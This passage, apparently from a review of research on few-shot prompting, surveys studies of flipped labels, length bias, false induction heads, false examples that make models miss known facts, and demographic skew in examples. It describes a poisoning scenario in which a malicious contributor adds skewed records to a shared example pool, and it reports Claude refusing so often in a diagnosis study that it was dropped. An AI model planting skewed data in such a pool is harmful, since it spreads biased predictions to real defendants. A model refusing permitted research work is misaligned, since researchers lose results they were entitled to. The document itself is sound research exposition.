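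Random labels are a mild test of whether false answers in the examples do harm. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels will still be right, and the wrong ones don't follow any other rule. Labels that are always wrong do suggest a rule, the reverse of the true one. Even in the study by Min and colleagues, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

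Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tried the harsher test on bigger models. They flipped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and the reverse. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the flipped labels would keep its accuracy, while one that followed them would fall below 50%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly gave the answer that the examples implied. Larger models also did much better than small ones when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings they could only have learned from the examples.

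Size was not the only factor. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, dropped to chance but not clearly below it. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on what it learned in training. But text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions, so such tuning doesn't always protect a model from flipped labels.

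Later studies mostly confirm that labels matter. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that flipped labels usually made models significantly worse on tasks they could otherwise do. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated Min and colleagues' test on newer models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Even at this size, performance varied a lot with the share of correct labels. More examples helped most of the models when three quarters of the labels were correct, but made them worse when a quarter or fewer were correct.

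The two views are therefore compatible. A model can recognise a familiar task despite a few wrong labels, and still follow the labels when enough of them are wrong in the same way. The number needed depends on the model, its training and the task. A single wrong label should do much less harm than a consistent error, such as a recruiter's belief that every Austrian university is German.

### Picking up patterns that do not matter

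Models also learn from features of the examples that are irrelevant to the task, such as length. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) chose correctly labelled examples so that one label always went with short texts and the other with long ones. They tested five models with up to 8 billion weights on seven two-label datasets, sorting the test texts into six groups by length. Accuracy was lower on texts whose length did not match the examples of their class. For instance, a long text that belonged to the "short" class was more likely to be mislabelled.

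The effect generally began at around eight examples and grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Size made no consistent difference among models of one family, which ranged from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, but the tests covered no larger models.

This is the same skewed link between group and label, but with length instead of gender. In the screening prompt with that fault, "German degree" and "male" predict the eight answers equally well. By Bayes' rule, examples that fit two rules equally well should not change the odds between them. Because the instruction mentions only degrees, it should keep the degree rule more likely than the gender rule.

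The irrelevant rule can become more likely with each example if it is easier to apply. Suppose the task is hard, so that the model gives each correct label a probability of only 0.8 under the intended rule but 0.95 under the length rule. Eight examples then multiply the odds of the length rule by (0.95/0.8)⁸, or about 4, and 32 examples multiply them by about 240. This would explain why longer prompts made the bias worse. It would also mean that skewed examples are most dangerous on tasks that are hard for the model, and the two datasets that Schoch and Ji feature most were designed to be hard. Gender is often easy to infer from a first name, so the same reasoning should apply to it, but their experiments did not test that.

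The same sensitivity to examples can also reduce bias. Schoch and Ji trained a model on length-biased data and then put randomly chosen examples in its prompt, which largely cancelled the bias. Examples with the opposite skew gave the model the opposite bias.

### Reading answers between layers

The experiments so far compare prompts with answers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked at what happens in between. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds something to a running internal state. Only after the last layer does the model convert this state into probabilities for the next word. Halawi and colleagues applied the same conversion after earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens:

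```
scores after layer ℓ = output matrix × normalise(internal state after layer ℓ)
```

This needs no extra training, and it shows which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models, the largest with 20 billion weights, on 14 text-classification datasets. To make false examples, they swapped the labels consistently, so every text of one class carried the label of another. With 40 examples, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, was right 65.5% of the time after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied rather than other wrong labels. The accuracy gap was about half as large when the labels were random or when only half of them were false.

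True and false examples led to about the same accuracy in the early layers, but the results split at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Accuracy kept rising in the later layers with true examples but fell with false ones. With false examples, the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped early, which is why Halawi and colleagues call the effect overthinking.

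Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct examples only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. Most of the damage from the late layers came from their attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier parts of the prompt. Switching off only these heads raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, while switching off only the other main components of those layers raised it to 38.0%.

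The result resembles hallucination despite knowledge, because a better answer is available partway through and later layers override it. But a gap of 16 points between true and false examples remained after the cut, so not all of the harm arises late. The effect was also clearest in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, the model with 20 billion weights, the same cut raised average accuracy with false examples by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Stopping at the critical layer also improved results on most datasets when the examples were correct, so some of the benefit does not depend on the examples being false.

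Following swapped labels might not be a mistake, since a user could want "positive" to mean "negative". To check whether the model was only learning a new code, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels of a sentiment task with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but stopping at an earlier layer no longer gave better results than chance. So with real labels, the middle layers were using the words' meanings, which the examples contradicted.

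### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible, which would attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input and make the model more likely to repeat them. In a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals with swapped labels, one head processing the word "beet" attended to the label "sport" that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They call these false induction heads, after the induction heads that earlier research had linked to copying patterns in text. They scored every head by its attention to the labels of same-class examples, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. High scores appeared from around the critical layers onwards.

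Halawi and colleagues then switched off the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1% of the total. This closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between true and false examples, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Switching off five random heads had almost no effect. They had picked the heads using only the toy dataset, yet removing them helped across the 14 real datasets, which is good evidence that the heads have the same function in different tasks.

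The result is weaker for realistic prompts, where only some of the examples are likely to be wrong. With half the labels false, removing the five heads closed 15% of the gap on average. It closed 66% on a dataset of poems, but on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the gap grew by 20%.

The newest model in the study, Llama 2 from 2023, showed the same split before its final answer. None of the 11 models reasoned before answering. More recent evidence on attention heads suggests that the findings on classification may not apply to factual recall. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that represent a whole task, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and added the result, called a function vector, to a prompt without examples. On factual-recall tasks, adding the vector partly made up for the missing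 examples in most of the models they tested. Results were much more mixed on tasks that required understanding a text, and in most of the models the two kinds of task relied largely on different heads.

Copying also can't explain every false answer. In classification, the wrong label is already in the prompt, so a head only has to repeat it, and the same is true of the Yes or No in the screening prompt. But if the examples give false chemical symbols and the model then answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, it can't have copied that word from the examples. The word must have come from the model's weights, and the examples can only have made a wrong answer more likely in general, as in the toy case of the inaccurate speaker.

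## Experiments with false answers in the examples

Simhi and colleagues measured how often false examples make a model miss questions it can answer. In one case, a Llama model under a neutral prompt reliably named Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of a united Germany in 1990. It answered "John F. Kennedy" after three false examples on other subjects, none of which mentioned Kennedy.

### Error rates after three false examples

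The experiment used three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights, none of them tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries. About 16,000 TriviaQA questions and 7,000 to 8,000 from Natural Questions counted as known for each model under the six-out-of-six test.

Simhi and colleagues then put three false question-and-answer pairs before each known question, drawn at random from 20 they had made with ChatGPT. Each false answer was of the same type as the correct one, such as Berlin for the capital of France or Jane Austen for the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. For comparison, they used a truthful prompt, which contained an instruction to be accurate and one correct example. The table shows the share of known questions that each model missed.

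| Model | TriviaQA, false examples | TriviaQA, truthful prompt | Natural Questions, false examples | Natural Questions, truthful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 15.9% | 4.0% | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama | 10.6% | 5.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| Mistral | 18.3% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 9.7% |

With so many questions, the margin of error on each figure is less than one point. All three models did worse after false examples, but by very different amounts. Gemma's error rate on TriviaQA quadrupled, while Llama's on Natural Questions rose by only a third.

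The two prompts also differ in wording and number of examples, so these gaps do not measure the effect of falsehood alone. The false-example prompt is closer to the one used to select the known questions, which had three correct examples and no instruction to be truthful. Since any change of format makes a model miss some questions, the truthful prompt probably causes more errors than three new correct examples would. If so, the harm from falsehood lies between the gap and the full error rate with false examples, which is 12 to 16 points for Gemma on TriviaQA and 4 to 16 points for Llama on Natural Questions. A run with three new correct examples would have narrowed these ranges.

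The false answers also varied in how wrong they were. One gave the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second, a common rounding, and another gave the number of continents as six, which schools in some countries teach. Each prompt used three pairs drawn from 20, so about 28% of the prompts would have included at least one of these two. Three clearly false answers might therefore do slightly more damage than the table shows.

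Even after false examples, most wrong answers came from missing knowledge. Assuming the models again missed every question they had failed in the first test, errors on questions they had answered correctly made up 7% to 27% of all errors. Someone tracking only overall accuracy could easily overlook the damage from the false examples, especially on hard questions.

The wording of the prompt also affects what can be concluded from a model's errors. An earlier version of the experiment, in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), used the same 20 pairs but introduced each false answer with "wrong answer:". The prompt ended with the same words, so a model that named green as the colour between red and yellow was following the prompt. The later version used the neutral label "answer:", so errors in that version are much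 better evidence of failed recall.

### Fewer errors than the Bayesian account predicts

In the toy case of the inaccurate speaker, three false examples raised the chance of another false answer to 0.89, or to 0.64 when a third kind of speaker was added. The models' actual error rates were between 0.11 and 0.24. If the other numbers in the two-speaker case stay the same, these rates imply that the probability of an inaccurate speaker rose only to between 0.07 and 0.22. A single false example should have raised that probability to 0.15, so three false examples had about as much effect as the theory predicts for one.

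The models may have treated the three errors as coming from one bad source, or they may have started with a much stronger expectation of true answers. For three independent errors to produce the observed rates, the prior odds of an inaccurate speaker would have to be 1 to 20,000 or longer, instead of 1 to 99. A fourth false example should change the error rate little if the errors share a source, but should push it above 50% if the prior is simply very strong. Simhi and colleagues also ran a version with five false examples, but they reported only how well their error classifiers worked on it, not its error rates.

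Wang and colleagues tested their small models with up to 32 examples, including on 17 factual-recall tasks. Adding mostly false examples made performance worse, but most of the change happened by the eighth example. This levelling off fits the shared-source explanation better than the strong-prior one. The evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues did not check which facts the models knew. All the examples in a task also had the same form, so a model might have learned a wrong rule for that task rather than a general expectation of errors.

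Describing an unreliable speaker raised error rates much less than showing false answers did. Another prompt in the experiment by Simhi and colleagues introduces two students, Alice and Bob. It implies that Bob is the weaker student and that he only needs to pass a hard test, which takes half marks. The prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes and ends with one correct example. The models missed 4.2–6.4% of the known TriviaQA questions and 9.0–13.9% of the known Natural Questions, at most 2.7 points more than under the truthful prompt. If the models had used all the evidence about who is speaking, this description should have raised their error rates more, although the correct example may have offset some of its effect.

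### Internal differences between the two kinds of error

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state differs between hallucinating despite knowing the answer and hallucinating out of ignorance. They recorded the state at the last token of each answer and trained linear classifiers, which are simple statistical models, to sort the answers into correct ones and the two kinds of error. After false examples, the classifiers were right 60–70% of the time, compared with about 50% under the milder prompts and 33% for guessing. When they only had to separate the two kinds of error, their accuracy sometimes approached 80%. These accuracies are too low to diagnose individual answers reliably, but they show that the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of error.

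Classifiers could also predict errors on known questions from the model's state at the end of the question, before it began to answer. This worked only when the classifiers were trained on data from the model's own errors. Classifiers trained on a generic set of true and false answers did no better than chance.

A classifier trained on errors after false examples also worked on errors under the Alice and Bob prompt, though its accuracy was about five points lower on average. This suggests that false examples mostly increase a kind of failure that also occurs without them. The classifier might instead be detecting that the model's knowledge of a fact is weak, but then mostly the same questions should fail under every prompt. *HACK*, which used the same three models, found only partial overlap. For any two of its prompt types, 29–47% of the questions that failed under at least one failed under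 both.

Different models had even fewer failures in common. The failures of two models overlapped by only 10–36% on questions that both could otherwise answer correctly, whether the prompt contained false examples or was written in the voice of a persona. A list of vulnerable questions for one model is therefore of little use for another.

*HACK* tested the distinction by changing the model's internal states directly. The researchers calculated the average difference between the states behind correct answers and those behind errors, then added it to 48 of the model's attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts but only 5–7% of those on unknown facts. The change supplies no new facts, so the corrected answers must have come from the weights. Simhi and colleagues also tried an instruction to be factual, which again worked far better on known facts.

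### Confident errors after a true example

*HACK* dropped the false examples and used four kinds of prompt, each with one true example. The models still got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong. After an example that correctly named George Washington as the first US president, Gemma gave "pentagon" as the term for a solid figure with five flat faces, although it had previously answered "pentahedron". Even the prompts that read like ordinary requests for help produced error rates of 3.7–5.2% on TriviaQA and 7.1–10.6% on Natural Questions.

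A model can be confident even when it gets a known fact wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested for this with the Alice and Bob prompt and another in which a child asks for help with a school project, each followed by one true example. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were above the confidence cut-off, and *HACK* found a similar range of 9–43% with its realistic prompts.

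These confident errors tended to recur. For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction-tuned models also made confident errors, and were often more confident when wrong. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had 0.9 or more. A Gemma model with 27 billion weights was at least as confident in its errors as the one with 9 billion.

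A filter that rejects uncertain answers will therefore miss many errors on known facts. Neither study measured confidence after false examples. These examples might leave a model uncertain between the right answer and a wrong one, which a filter could detect, or they might make it confident in the wrong one.

In the confidence study, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues also found that automatic scoring by exact match wrongly counted some synonyms and rewordings as errors, especially with instruction-tuned models. Their deliberately strict clean-up removed 10–45% of the apparent hallucinations. *HACK* checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found that only one was a correct answer. The error rates after false examples come from base models and are probably roughly accurate, but the same scoring could overstate a chat model's errors.

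### When true examples help recall

Correct examples can also improve answers, as they did for GPT-3 on TriviaQA. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, found that GPT-3.5 got only 7.31% of a sample of medical questions right without examples. Its accuracy rose with more examples, though the gains shrank after the third.

Better recall may explain only part of this improvement. Some of the tests involved unusual tasks, such as judging a randomly suggested answer or noticing that "None of the above" had replaced the correct option. The model also had to reply in a fixed, machine-readable format. Examples would make the tasks and format clearer even if they did not improve the model's medical knowledge. Pal and colleagues did not test which facts GPT-3.5 knew, so their result shows that examples can reduce wrong answers, but not that they help a model recall what it knows.

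True examples should also do less to offset an error elsewhere in the prompt if they are obscure. Those used by Simhi and colleagues were all elementary, such as Paris being the capital of France, but a specialist might use only obscure facts. In the toy case, the probability of an inaccurate speaker is just 0.002 after one false answer and two true answers to easy questions. If the two true answers are too obscure for the model to verify, they don't affect the probability, which stays at 0.15.

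True examples might also do harm. If a model has learned incorrectly that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a true example that says Canberra will contradict what it learned. Several such examples could make the model predict errors, even though every example is correct. The Bayesian account implies this effect, but the experiments with false examples do not test for it.

In a related experiment that used statements rather than worked examples, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. In the Pythia models, adding true statements about other countries' capitals before the question generally made the false answer less common, and longer lists had a stronger effect. This suggests that true statements can counteract a false one. But the experiment measured only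 how often the models gave the false capital, so some may have named another city from the list instead of the right one.

### How much any added text suppresses recall

Any text added to a prompt, true or false, might interfere with recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that added text, even when irrelevant, made six models disregard a known answer in more than 60% of cases. The results in *HACK* suggest a much smaller effect for few-shot prompts, since one true example and some harmless wording led to errors on at most 14% of known questions.

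The effect of irrelevant text also depends on the model. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant biology between the false capital and the question, the share of false answers from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same text often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points. Wording mattered even more, since changing the question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted one Qwen model's share of answers from memory by up to 95 points. Experiments with false examples should therefore use more than one template.

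Text that directly contradicts the correct answer has a far stronger effect, even on recent models. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence about the fact in question before each of 450 questions, mostly about books and films. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1% of the time. Many of the facts were obscure, and without the false sentence the models had answered only 62% and 52% of the questions correctly. But even when the prompt also included GPT-5.5's own earlier answer, the model switched to the false one on 98.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

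These figures can't be compared directly with the 11–24% error rates after false examples. Here the false sentence supplies the answer, and a user who states something and then asks about it may want the model to accept it, so the figures show how readily a model repeats a claim from its prompt. False examples about other facts give the model no answer to copy, so the errors that follow them show how far false answers spread to other subjects.

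How often a model defers to the document depends heavily on the user's instructions. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but Llama 4 Maverick still gave it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, had much less success with a similar instruction. They told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and added a passage as a distraction. The model chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, but only 33.7% of the time when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The two experiments used different models, but also different materials. Sun and colleagues used full passages and questions with more than one defensible answer, where changing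 an answer is more reasonable than it is for a question about who directed a film.

In their experiments, GPT-5.2 kept its original answer 71.8% of the time when the contradicting passage was implausible, so obvious errors misled it less than believable ones. The Bayesian account predicts the reverse for few-shot examples, because an obvious error is stronger evidence of an unreliable speaker. Simhi and colleagues used false answers that were similar in kind to the true ones but did not vary how obvious the errors were. Varying this could show whether models treat a false example more like a bad source or more like a sign of what kind of text they are continuing.

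### Which facts are most at risk

Well-known facts are harder to override. When Jeripity Venkata let models answer first and then showed them a source that contradicted their answer, Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 72% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same difference. Some of this difference may arise because the models had less correct knowledge of the obscure subjects to begin with. Fouilhé and colleagues similarly found that 17 of their 31 models stuck to the true capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. Their largest model, with 32 billion weights, showed no such link.

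If false examples work the same way, they will most reduce a model's recall of facts about people and places that appear less often in training text. A prompt with no demographic content could then reduce recall more for some groups than for others. This is only a hypothesis, because both studies sorted facts by popularity, not by the people they concern. A researcher could test it by selecting questions about different groups that a model answers correctly six times out of six, putting the same true or false examples before each question, and comparing the new errors by group.

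## Experiments that vary which groups appear in the examples

Few-shot examples can all have true answers and still include mostly men, or mostly women with low incomes. Three groups of researchers have tested how such imbalances affect models. Recasens and colleagues had models write artificial records of people, Xu and colleagues had them diagnose medical images, and Hu and colleagues had them predict incomes.

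### Proportions copied into new records

People who have too few real records, such as staff at a small hospital with rare cases, sometimes show a model the records they have and ask it to generate more. Recasens and colleagues studied this use with four open models: Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. Each prompt contained between 20 and 100 complete records as examples and usually asked for two new ones. The researchers repeated the request until they had 5,000 new records for each setting.

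The researchers began with Adult, a US census dataset that lists people's age, education, job, sex and race, and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They raised the share of Black people among the examples step by step and left the other fields unchanged. In all four models, the share of Black people in the output rose in a nearly straight line. The same happened with women when the researchers raised the number of women in the examples. This means that no skew in the examples is small enough to be safe, and doubling the skew roughly doubles its effect.

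The line was steeper when the prompt contained more examples. With 20 examples, the output stayed closer to the model's default, and with 80 it came close to the proportions in the prompt. This fits the mixture described earlier, in which the examples gain weight relative to the model's defaults as their number grows. It also means that adding more examples from the same skewed source distorts the output further instead of diluting the skew. Extra examples make the output more realistic only if they represent the population.

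The main prompt told the models to mirror the distributions in the examples, so they may have copied the skew because they were instructed to. Recasens and colleagues therefore also tested Mistral-7B and Granite-8B with a prompt that asked only for realistic records, and disparities between groups still grew with the skew in the examples. But a user who shows a model 80 records and asks for more will often want the same proportions, so the copying is a fault only if the examples are unrepresentative.

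### Links between group and label

Recasens and colleagues next kept the numbers of men and women equal, by asking for one of each, and skewed only their incomes. In every set of examples, half of the men were high earners, while the share of high earners among the women varied. The share among the women in the output closely followed the share in the examples, and the share among the men stayed near half. The effect was again stronger with 80 examples than with 20.

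Qwen-70B followed the women's rate most closely of the four models. Mistral-7B also somewhat changed the incomes it gave men, even though nothing about men in the prompt had changed. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same developer, changed them less. The larger models therefore seem to learn more precisely which group a pattern applies to. This is useful when the pattern is true, but it also means they apply a false pattern specifically to that group. Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

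Some patterns appear only when gender and race are considered together. In their examples, Recasens and colleagues made high incomes more common among Black women and White men, and less common among White women and Black men. The invented figures below show the share of high earners in an extreme version of this pattern, with four groups of equal size.

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
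| Black | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| White | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Black and White | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who compared women with men, and then Black people with White people, would find no difference in the examples. Yet as the skew grew, Granite-8B gave high incomes to more Black women and White men, while the rates for Black men and White women levelled off or fell. The groups already differed before the skew, when the model gave high incomes to between roughly 30% and 50% of each. An employer who checks a screening prompt for gender bias and racial bias separately, but never for the two combined, would miss this kind of problem.

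### What a classifier learns from the records

People usually use artificial records to train another model, so a skew in the records can spread to that model. To measure this, Recasens and colleagues used Compas, a set of US records that give defendants' race and criminal history and whether they reoffended. They imagined a shared pool of examples to which a malicious contributor adds records that look ordinary but all link African Americans with reoffending. The prompt contained 80 examples. Either 0%, 30% or 60% came from this contributor, a share called the bias fraction, and the rest were real.

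They then trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on each set of 5,000 artificial records and tested it on real defendants. The table shows the statistical parity difference, first in the artificial records and then in the classifier's predictions. A figure of −0.13 means African Americans got the favourable label ("no new offence") 13 percentage points less often than everyone else.

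| Model | Records, 0% | Records, 30% | Records, 60% | Classifier, 0% | Classifier, 30% | Classifier, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.43 | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Qwen-70B | −0.51 | −0.72 | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.57 |

When 30% of the examples were skewed, the gap in Granite's records nearly doubled, and the gap in the classifier's predictions grew even more. A classifier trained on real records had a gap of −0.13. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.59 to 0.56, so overall performance barely reflected the growing disparity. Removing race from the classifier's inputs reduced the disparity, but the disparity still grew slightly as the skew increased, probably because other fields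 in the records had become linked to race.

A bias fraction of 30% is larger than it sounds, because every skewed example concerns the same group. If half of the 56 real examples described African Americans, and half of those people had reoffended, the 24 skewed examples would raise the group's reoffending rate in the prompt from 50% to 73%. On that assumption, Granite reproduced about half of the skew, since the gap in its records grew by 12 points.

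The same method can also narrow a gap. In a dataset on diabetes, the skewed examples linked people in their twenties with the disease, the opposite of the existing difference between age groups. The parity difference in Granite's records went from 0.21 to −0.03 at a bias fraction of 60%. Whether skewed examples widen or narrow a disparity depends on the model's initial disparity and the direction of the skew.

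The direction of the Compas results is more certain than their size. For Mistral-7B at 30%, Recasens and colleagues report −0.38 in one place and −0.28 in another for what appears to be the same setting, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. They calculated that deviation by splitting one set of records into five blocks, so it doesn't measure how much a new run would differ. Their comparison of several classifiers trained on Granite's records also conflicts with the table above. In that comparison, the random forest's gap shrinks from −0.52 without skewed examples to −0.41 with 60%, while the gap grows by 4 to 10 points for the other three classifiers. The finding that the records themselves became more skewed against African Americans is better supported, since it held in all four models.

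### Diagnosis by skin tone and sex

Xu and colleagues tested models on answering questions rather than writing new records. They showed photographs of skin lesions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked whether each lesion was malignant. In a second task, they asked whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Each example contained an image, the question and the correct answer, so a model could infer the patient's skin tone or sex only from the image.

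The skin test set had 52 images of light skin and 52 of dark skin, and about a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant. The chest test set covered 100 patients, 50 men and 50 women, and half of each group had a pneumothorax. The examples came from larger, separate pools of images. The researchers ran each experiment three times, with different examples in different orders.

The test for group majority-label bias kept the number of examples constant and widened the gap between the two groups' shares of positive labels, using only correct labels. For instance, a prompt might contain many malignant lesions on dark skin and few on light skin. In most cases, the models then gave positive diagnoses more often to the group with more positive examples. The two groups' predicted rates were up to 30 points apart on the skin images, compared with about 10 points between men and women on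 the chest images.

Xu and colleagues think the difference arises because a model has to recognise a group before it can apply a separate rate to it. All three models could identify skin tone from the photographs very accurately without any examples. They were much worse at identifying a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even with up to 50 examples. If their explanation is right, the bias will grow as models get better at recognising groups. It should also be strong in text, where a first name or a pronoun often reveals a person's gender.

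The explanation rests on a comparison of two tasks that differ in many other ways, including how common the disease was. GPT-4o also doesn't fit the explanation, because it seemed better than the other models at recognising sex, but its chest diagnoses varied less with the examples. When a peer reviewer asked about this, Xu and colleagues suggested that safety training may discourage a model from using sex in a diagnosis even when it can recognise it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Unless someone measures the effect of safety training separately, the expanded explanation could fit either result.

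The experiments could not measure a model's bias when it refused to answer, so refusals are not evidence that a model is unbiased. Claude refused so often that Xu and colleagues dropped it from two of the chest experiments, the one that varied how common pneumothorax was overall and the one with balanced examples. All three models refused to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, however the researchers worded the request. One reviewer pointed out that Claude's instructions told it to ensure demographic fairness, which may have made it more cautious.

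### A gap despite balanced examples

Balancing the labels within each group should remove the kind of skew that made predictions differ between groups. Xu and colleagues therefore gave both groups the same rate of disease in the examples, matched it to the rate in the test set, and changed only the number of examples. GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin without examples, but roughly 10 percentage points more often for dark skin with balanced examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of around 20 points in the same direction without examples, and the examples reduced it slightly. Neither model developed a clear gap between men and women on the chest images.

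The result for GPT-4o is important if it holds, because nobody checking the prompt would find anything wrong with it. But with 52 test images for each skin tone, 10 points is only about five images. A reviewer also objected that each group had only about 12 malignant lesions and that three runs were too few. Xu and colleagues replied that they were mainly comparing average predictions, which should depend little on the choice of test images. They added that most of their findings were statistically significant, though some were not.

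Their reply is convincing for the experiments that skewed the labels, where the same images got different diagnoses as the prompt changed, but less so for the gap that appeared with balanced examples. The examples evidently changed GPT-4o's answers about these images, but a few unusual lesions could have produced the difference between skin tones. A test on several hundred other patients would show whether the gap is general.

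As the number of examples grew, GPT-4o's F1 score rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin, or equal numbers of both. This is hard to explain, because examples of light skin should have helped patients with light skin if the model learned most about the group it saw. Xu and colleagues do not know the cause. The examples may have made GPT-4o less likely to call lesions on light skin malignant and more likely to call lesions on dark skin malignant, so that it missed fewer cancers on dark skin. In that case, the gap in predictions and the gap in F1 would be two measurements of the same change.

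### Women, men and predicted income

Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to predict from the Adult census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They varied the share of women and the share of low earners among eight examples. The test set had 512 people, split equally among high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men, so a perfect model would classify half of each sex as high earners.

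Their main measure was the parity ratio, the share of women the model classified as high earners divided by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The table gives averages over five draws of the examples. The two columns of rates are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hu and colleagues report.

| Examples | Parity ratio | Women called high earners | Men called high earners | Accuracy |
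|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 15% | 38% | 68.6% |
| Four women, four men, incomes balanced | 0.65 | 31% | 48% | 73.1% |
| Eight women, incomes balanced | 0.68 | 33% | 49% | 73.3% |
| Eight women, all with the same income level | 0.67 | 32% | 48% | 72.3% |

Without examples, the model classified too few people as high earners, especially women. Adding examples raised the rate for both sexes, but more for women, so the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 17 with balanced examples and 16 with examples of women only. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's exaggerates this improvement, because it moves towards 1 whenever both rates rise by the same amount. If the gap had stayed at 22 points while the men's rate rose to 48%, the ratio would still have risen to 0.53.

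Hu and colleagues conclude that examples should favour the underrepresented group, but the advantage of women-only examples over balanced ones could easily be due to chance. Three of the five women-only draws had ratios between 0.63 and 0.66, the same range as the balanced draws, and the other two had 0.71 and 0.73. The difference looks clear only because the reported standard errors are too small. They equal the standard deviation divided by five, the number of draws, instead of by the square root of five. Once corrected, the standard error of the 0.03 difference is about 0.02.

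### Switching genders and incomes

Hu and colleagues edited the records of eight women and eight men, half of each group with high incomes, to separate the effect of gender from that of other details, such as jobs and working hours. They changed only the recorded sex in one test and only the income in the other. The table shows the parity ratio after each change.

| Change to the examples | Starting with eight women | Starting with eight men |
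|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Sex switched until half were women | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Sex switched in all eight | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| All incomes set to one level | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| All incomes set to the other level | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Relabelling women's records as men's gave a ratio of 0.59, and so did relabelling men's records as women's. This is roughly midway between the ratios for the two original sets, so the word for the person's sex seems to account for about half of the difference between them, and the rest of the record for the other half. An employer who removes names and pronouns from the examples might therefore remove only part of the examples' influence.

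Switching the sex of the people in the examples changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points and mainly affected who got the favourable answer. When all eight women became men, the share of high-earning men the model identified correctly rose by 5.5 points, but the share of low-earning men it wrongly called high earners also rose, by 4.7 points. False incomes lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 points and reduced the ratio in every case. However, setting all eight incomes to one level makes half the answers false and also removes all variety from the labels, so this test combines two faults.

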